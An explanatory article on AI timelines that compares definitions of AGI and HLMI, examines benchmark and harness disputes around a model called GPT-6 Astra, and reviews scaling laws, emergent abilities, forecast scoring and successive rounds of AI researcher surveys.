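# Predicting when AI will exceed human intelligence, and what follows from not knowing

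## What would count as exceeding human intelligence

Researchers, companies and governments try to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass people at intellectual work. People in the field call these forecasts timelines, and careful timelines give probabilities over a range of dates instead of a single year. The date determines how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems that such machines would bring, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes in reporting on a large survey of AI researchers. The date also affects slower decisions, such as what to teach children who will start work in the 2040s.

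"Exceeding human intelligence" could mean many things, and forecasters' dates depend heavily on which meaning they choose. Calculators passed people at arithmetic decades ago, but nobody thought that was enough. At the other extreme, a machine might outdo every person at every intellectual task years before it is widely used. Forecasters use several thresholds between these extremes.

### How current models work and how researchers score them

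The systems at issue are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this across enormous collections of text, then train the model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve. Scaling means training with more data and more compute (the amount of calculation), or letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. Performance has risen regularly with scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, counts this regularity among the forecasting inputs with predictive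 value.

Engineers do not program the resulting skills by hand. Developers can read every number in the network, but the numbers do not by themselves explain why the model answers as it does. Interpretability research tries to explain this by tracing the model's behaviour to its internal workings.

For now, developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Some companies train on material very close to the test questions, which inflates their models' scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can do the tasks in the benchmark, but weaker evidence of its other abilities.

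### The thresholds

The most demanding common threshold comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The survey's second threshold, full automation of labour, is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

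The respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, and Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years in the survey's latest round. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the change of wording to make little difference. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more familiar but looser term. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, traces an early definition to 1997: systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter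 than humans", which doesn't mention autonomy or economic value.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with several levels in 2023 instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and performance. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Some AGI already exists by this definition, since *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the scale places systems from about 2024 at "Emerging AGI". Asking when AGI will arrive therefore means asking when systems will reach a particular level.

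*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human cognition based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

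The automated coder is a much narrower threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term for an AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of its staff, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Forecasters care about this one kind of work because it produces the next AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a broader threshold, "Recursive AI", which would run all of AI research and development without human input.

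Superintelligence goes beyond all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define it as an AI that far outperforms humans intellectually in "virtually all domains of interest". Even this term overlaps with AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, including one that requires the machine to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which many people would call superintelligence.

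| Threshold | Which humans are the standard | Which tasks count | Does cost count? | Capability or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, level unstated | Every task, physical ones included | Yes, machines must be cheaper | Capability |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers, level unstated | Every occupation | Yes, machines must be cheaper | Capability |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | "Humans", level unstated | Most economically valuable work | Not mentioned | Capability |
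| AGI, DeepMind's "Competent" level | Median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | No | Capability |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities, nothing physical | No | Capability |
| Automated coder | Programmers at an AI company | Coding | Not in Lee's summary | Capability |
| Superintelligence | Humans in general, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest | No | Capability |

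The last column is uniform, and yet people often read actual use into these terms. Sarma and colleagues do so themselves: their summary describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. For HLMI they take the wording of an older survey, in which machines do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That is a far lower bar than every task, better and more cheaply. (Language models drafted most of their report's text, as they disclose, but people make the same slip.)

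Forecasts about AI can refer to three different stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then products and workplaces adopt it; then it affects productivity, employment or national security. The gaps between stages could be long or short. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

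Some definitions are based on AI's effects. "Transformative AI" is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered using $100 billion in profit as a test. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent, and they are surely right that profit is a poor measure of intelligence, though it is easy to audit.

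### Three hard cases

Suppose a system outdoes every mathematician but cannot run an office. It would not meet the definitions of HLMI, full automation or the standard in OpenAI's charter, since mathematics is a small part of paid work. Under DeepMind's scheme, it would be a highly capable narrow system, like AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The scoring used by Hendrycks and colleagues distinguishes it less clearly from a general system, because the total is a plain sum and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% despite a kind of amnesia caused by having no long-term memory storage.

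*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds that general intelligence means adequacy across all the domains, and varies how harshly the average treats weak ones. With ability scores x₁ to x₁₀, the generalised average is

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. At p = 0.5 the same ten scores give 49%. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for GPT-5 because one of its ten scores is zero. The same data can therefore give GPT-5 57% or zero, depending on a judgment about what "general" means.

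The stricter reading fits the word better, but a threshold that depends on AI's weakest ability may be reached only after much of what people wanted to be warned about has happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of general intelligence could already be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

A group of specialised systems, such as one for law, one for surgery and one for bookkeeping, might together cover every field. The survey definitions use the plural "machines", so the group would satisfy them if it were good and cheap enough. Full automation requires only that someone could build the machines, not that anyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count the group as AGI, because they test a single AI on all ten abilities. An employer might not care about the difference, but someone worried about one system pursuing its own plan across many fields would care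 a good deal.

A system that matched experts at ten times their cost would fail to qualify as HLMI or full automation on cost alone. It would also fail the definition used by LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, which Lee gives as beating the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Cost is irrelevant under DeepMind's levels and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. These seem better for judging danger, because a government or a criminal group might willingly pay ten times as much for expert work from a system it can copy and run without rest. The survey definitions, which include cost, are better for predicting wages.

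### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

These cases became real in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which reports both remarks, notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

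Much of the excitement came from one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

The difference lies in the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it retains and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the OpenAI-style harness, well above its best result in the standard one. A harness built by Nvidia also took Anthropic's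 Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

OpenAI had made this point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The Decoder reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up, and ARC Prize's reply that only a standard set-up allows a fair comparison. Both are correct, but they apply to different questions. The right figures for comparing Astra with Sol are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. The better figure for judging whether any machine can now solve these games is 99.9%, because any developer can use the features behind it and no one makes human players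 forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize adds, reasonably, that it would expect a future AGI to succeed in the standard harness too.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It measures efficiency by counting moves, against a baseline from about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But Astra had not met the cost condition of HLMI, even for these puzzles. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, so the same sum would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts, far more than there are games in the benchmark.

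The games are puzzles with fixed rules and closed goals. When ARC Prize launched them, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In September, it called the result a major milestone but still wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

Evidence from other sources suggests uneven abilities, like those of the mathematician who cannot run an office. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. The gap is only suggestive, because percentages on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. The Next Web reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor at long stretches of knowledge work but worse at banking support and on a benchmark weighted by economic value. As with the group of specialists,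 some achievements also belong to different systems. OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem in fluid dynamics within days of the AGI claims, but a different and stronger internal model had produced it, and AGI Society rightly declines to credit one system with another's achievements.

AGI arrived before Astra by the standard of DeepMind's lowest level, but it clearly has not arrived by the survey definitions. Whether it has arrived under OpenAI's charter depends on what "most economically valuable work" covers, and the scores above do not settle the question.

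Researchers given the same definition of AGI still disagree about whether it already exists. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% (23 people) said that such a system already exists, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. If the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share who think AGI exists could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%, but nothing in the published account suggests that they were. The poll therefore shows that some researchers hold this view, but not how common it is or whether it is true.

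### Events that someone can judge

A forecast of a date only makes sense if people can later tell whether the event happened. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its October 2026 edition with the prediction "AGI 2027". The report scores its own predictions every year, which most forecasters don't do, but Lee notes that it gave no definition of AGI to score this one against. Without a definition, Huang could already call the prediction correct, while a critic could look at the same models in 2028 and call it wrong.

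Even a precisely worded definition can be hard to apply. HLMI has one of the most exact definitions in use, yet no one could test a machine on every task, and people can disagree about whether a machine that nobody has built is "feasible". The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is easier to apply because anyone can run its tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions by whether they can settle a claim that AGI has arrived, rates the intelligence-testing family highly for its measurements and its clear human standard. But it also finds that the definition leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

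A workable target might be a list of tasks fixed in advance. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten, and eight successes would count as strong evidence of generality. An observer can check whether a machine has completed the tasks, so a forecast can give a date for when it will. But the list omits some abilities, and a machine could pass eight of the ten and still be unable to run an office.

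## What it means for the date to be predictable

Defining the event in advance lets people check a forecast afterwards, but the date may still be hard to predict. Predictability comes in degrees, and forecasters have standard ways of measuring it.

### Grading a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance occur. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is, so "between 2029 and 2032" is sharper than "this century". Skill is improvement over a simple baseline, such as giving every event even odds.

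The Brier score grades probabilities for yes/no events. For a single event it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many events. Zero is perfect, and lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of ten AI milestones, and six of them happen. Each milestone that happens adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the total, and each one that doesn't adds 0.2² = 0.04. The forecaster's score is the average, (6 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.40, and lower is better. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

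Calibration alone would not have helped much, because most of the possible improvement comes from knowing which milestones will happen. A forecaster who said 60% every time would have matched the frequency exactly and scored 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. One who gave 90% to the six milestones that happened and 10% to the other four would have scored 0.01.

A forecast of a date can be split into yes/no questions, such as whether AGI will exist by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040, but a single arrival date settles them all. If AGI arrives in 2029, a forecaster who expected it in 2060 does badly on every question for the same reason, and nobody can tell from this one case whether the forecaster was careless or unlucky. Measuring calibration requires many separate events, and Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts to do it.

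### Why a good forecast should not drift predictably

Revisions to a forecast can reveal a fault before the event arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance today but feels sure of saying 50% next year. Whatever justifies that expectation is already a reason to say 50% now. In general, today's probability P should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by the chance of each:

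P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …

For example, the forecaster might be waiting for the results of a large training run. There is a 40% chance of a good result, which would raise the forecast to 45%, and a 60% chance of a poor one, which would lower it to 20%. The average is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%, which is today's forecast. The forecast will change, but the forecaster has no reason to expect it to rise or fall on average.

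Until AGI arrives, a well-informed forecaster's date should on average gradually move later, because each year that passes without AGI rules out a possible arrival date. Someone who gives each year from 2027 to 2046 an equal chance has an average date of 2036.5. If 2027 ends without AGI, the average of the remaining years is 2037. Sarma and colleagues report that the dates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have instead all moved earlier over the past five years.

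A single large revision is not a sign of a mistake, since real surprises happen. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters keep underreacting to the evidence. A short run is much weaker evidence of this, because even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all point to earlier dates one time in eight. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but it probably does so only a little, because the people using each method saw the same new models and may all have been reacting to the same surprise.

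Even clear evidence of drift would not show what the right date is. A forecaster convinced that the usual dates are too late should make the whole correction at once, and would then have no reason to expect further drift.

### What scaling laws predict

Claims that AI progress is predictable can refer to a model's training loss, its score on a particular task, or the date of a broad threshold such as AGI. Developers can predict loss fairly well, task scores less well and dates least well.

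Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law when model size, data or compute grows, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

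The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The A term adds the loss due to the model's limited size, and the B term adds the loss due to limited training data. Researchers estimate the constants by training many smaller models.

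The gains are regular but small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the exponents are small in many language-model experiments, so large increases in scale reduce loss only modestly. If α were 0.08, for example, making the model ten times larger would multiply the A term by 10^−0.08 ≈ 0.83, a cut of 17%, and halving that term would take a model about 5,800 times larger. The exponents also vary between experiments, so the same work treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

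Extrapolating these laws has already misled developers once. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. Many companies followed this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

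Hoffmann and colleagues' own formula also becomes less accurate when predicting training runs with much more compute. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that it fitted the full original dataset well, but its predictions got worse when they fitted it only to lower-compute runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times more compute. Their alternative, which models the training process itself, predicted better for runs with up to 1,000 times more compute. But their largest runs used about a ten-thousandth of Gopher's compute, so it is unclear how well the method would predict the largest models.

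In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that finding a scaling law depends on careful work. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

These formulas predict loss, so getting a year from them requires further forecasts of how much compute developers will buy and how quickly their methods will improve.

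### Do new abilities arrive without warning?

Loss is an average over a vast range of text, so any one skill has little effect on it. A skill can therefore change abruptly while the average improves smoothly, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season. In one of their examples, adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%.

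Ganguli and colleagues add that developers may not discover a model's skill until someone happens to ask for it. They find it awkward that predictable loss makes larger models a safer investment even though unpredictable abilities make the consequences of releasing them hard to anticipate.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Experts can easily misread scores that stay flat. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, with no major change of design.

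The jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is

p^L.

For a 20-step task, a success rate of 80% per step means completing the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step the overall rate is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden new ability when researchers count only completed tasks.

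The evidence for this account is good. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Using many more test questions, they showed that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

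Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation and found that, on six tasks, loss improved in small models before accuracy did. But they could not use this to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise, and they doubted that harsh scoring could explain every case. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the reply did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

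Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that much of the apparent suddenness comes from scoring, but that is only partly reassuring for a forecaster. An employer needs the finished task, so the jump from 36% to 82% matters even if the steps improved smoothly. Predicting the jump also requires a very precise estimate of the success rate per step. A forecaster who knows only that it will be between 95% and 99% cannot say whether the model will fail most 20-step tasks or complete most of them. Real mistakes are also not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that checks its work and corrects mistakes could do better than the formula implies.

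### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Gentler scoring does not always make results predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On one science test, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, among everything it could have written, was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to about 40%. The Brier score, which had smoothed out the jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore the correlation.

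To forecast whether a model will answer a question correctly, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 30%, but also raises the probability of one wrong answer from 10% to 35%. Its loss on the correct answer improves, but it now chooses the wrong one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, rose and fell, or got worse. The experimental set-up also mattered, as scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one research group's set-up and an irregular one in another's. The paper describes this unreliability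 as a problem with current practice that better techniques might solve.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its detailed losses. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard scaling formula, and it also worked on kinds of models and tasks that it had not seen in training. This is progress in predicting scores on existing tests, but the method starts from a record of earlier scores, and nobody has such a record for a threshold like AGI.

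In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out two conditions that a measure must meet for its trend to forecast AGI. Progress on the measure must be regular enough to extrapolate, and reaching a certain level must reliably imply that human-level AI has arrived. Loss nearly meets the first condition, but nobody knows what level of loss would amount to AGI. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret but harder to predict, and even Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not settle whether Astra was AGI.

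### When expert judgement is reliable

Without such a measure, forecasters rely partly on judgement. The psychologist James Shanteau listed the conditions in which experts tend to judge well, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied his list to AI. The table compares his conditions with the task of dating AGI as it stands in late 2026.

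| Experts judge well when | Does dating AGI meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Conditions stay the same | No, methods and spending keep changing |
| They judge things, not behaviour | Partly, but companies and governments affect the date |
| They agree about what they are judging | No, definitions differ |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Loss is, but broad abilities are much less so |
| People expect some errors | Yes |
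| The task repeats | No, AGI arrives once |
| They get feedback | Only on smaller milestones |
| Objective analysis is possible | Partly, using benchmarks and data on compute |
| They can divide up the problem | Partly |
| They have tools to aid decisions | Yes, but few independent checks of those tools |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that tolerance of errors was the only condition that AI timelines clearly met. The situation has improved since 2014, because short-range forecasts can now be checked against new models and benchmarks every few months. But the most important conditions for learning, quick feedback and repeated cases, still don't hold for AGI itself. An AI researcher who sees the results of hundreds of training runs may become good at predicting the next one, but that experience gives no direct practice in predicting what machines will do in 2045.

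Knowledge of the field may not be enough to beat a simple baseline. According to MIRI, the political scientist Philip Tetlock found that simple trend extrapolation was hard to beat in his large collection of political forecasts. Similarly, most participants at the 1989 world computer chess championship expected a machine to beat the human champion later than it did, while extrapolation gave almost exactly the right year.

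AGI's date should be much easier to predict by extrapolation if AGI needs only more compute and steady engineering than if it needs new ideas. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which is progress through known kinds of effort, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody has a good way to predict when an insight will come. MIRI gives the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, who in the 1920s reportedly predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved first, then Fermat's last theorem, and then a result about the number √2 raised to the power √2. Mathematicians proved the last of these within a few years and Fermat's theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis remains open.

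### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

A date can be predictable even when it is far off. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know the laws of motion and have tested them many times. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, and their long-range forecasts take so long to resolve that there is little direct evidence about their accuracy. Someone who makes 20-year forecasts might see the results of only two successive rounds in a career.

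Researchers surveyed in 1973 most often said that computers would take more than 50 years to show intelligence at an adult human level. They were correct by the stricter definitions of AGI, since GPT-4, released in 2023, scored only 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. As MIRI points out, "more than 50 years" covers both 60 years and several thousand. The answer was right largely because it was so broad, and it shows little about whether experts can predict the right decade.

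In 2013, MIRI advised against being 70% confident either that AI would arrive within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. A forecaster could follow this advice and put the chance of AI by 2043 at either 65% or 5%, and those forecasts would justify very different policies.

To improve forecasts, Michael Horowitz and Tetlock, quoted by MIRI, recommend stating numerical probabilities, comparing them with the average of other forecasts, and naming in advance the signs that would show which scenario is unfolding. A 20-year forecast with a milestone every year or two would provide feedback long before the final date. Accurate milestone predictions would support that date only if the milestones lead towards AGI, which is disputed.

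## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Long-range AI forecasts depend partly on judgement, so many people begin by asking what AI researchers think. The longest-running survey of them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. The press usually quotes the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, according to the combined answers. That year has moved from 2061 to 2042.

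### Four rounds of the survey

In 2016, Grace and her collaborators wrote to all 1,634 people who had presented a paper the year before at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to MIT Technology Review's *Experts Predict When Artificial Intelligence Will Exceed Human Performance*. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers from six conferences and journals, and 15% took part. In December 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. Portfolio reports that 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

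AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the latest round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

The dates below come from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for the last.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap |
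|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Press accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round instead of 2060. The likely source is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which put HLMI 37 years away, in 2059. Grace and colleagues also use the 37-year figure in their later paper, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

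Most of the change in forecasts came between 2022 and 2023, in the months after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues it recruited from in 2023, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool does not explain the change.

The same respondents' forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The predicted dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents thought most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so the dates had little room to move earlier. Still, the contrast suggests that many researchers changed their general impression of the field's speed more than their view of any particular skill.

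### Who did not answer

A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the 2023 round, citing an analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but the analysis predicts about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts wrote to each researcher individually, offered payment, sent reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

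Some critics suspect that the survey dwells on human extinction, driving sceptics away or leading other respondents towards alarming answers. Grace replies that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Her team also tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered.

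This is a good answer to the charge that sceptics opted out, but much of it concerns the survey's estimates of risk, not its dates. For instance, Grace shows that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. They may still have given a different date for HLMI. Data on where people studied are more useful for judging the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date.

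Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws its list from. Portfolio notes that the heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the typical outside expert does. If their research staff agree with them, including more of them would make the forecast date earlier still. Company researchers have seen models that nobody outside has, which is a reason to give their views more weight, but many also have a financial interest in rapid progress.

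The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the respondents had seen neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 Astra. The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so there is no steady rate for working out how many more years to subtract.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve, in one of two ways. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimate the probability within fixed periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years.

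The two versions of the question cover the same information but produce very different answers. In 2023, people who named a year put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives a simpler example, the job of shop assistant. Respondents who were asked how likely machines were to be able to do this job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of the respondents who were instead asked to name the year at which the chance reached 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Perhaps a list of periods acts as a hint, so that a respondent who sees "40 years" assumes the event could easily be that far away.

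This effect is larger than the whole shift between 2022 and 2023, but it does not explain that shift, because AI Impacts used both versions in every round. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The survey therefore seems to be stronger evidence that researchers' expectations have changed than of what those expectations are.

### Why full automation comes so much later

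The 56-year gap in the 2024 answers is the smallest so far, but it is still very large for two such similar questions. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called the gap the weirdest part of the 2023 results and asked whether researchers really expect society to have machines that are better at everything and then leave them unused for generations. This is a fair description of the combined curves, but it may not describe many individuals, because 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and only 774 answered the one about full automation, so more than half of those who gave a date for HLMI gave none for full automation.

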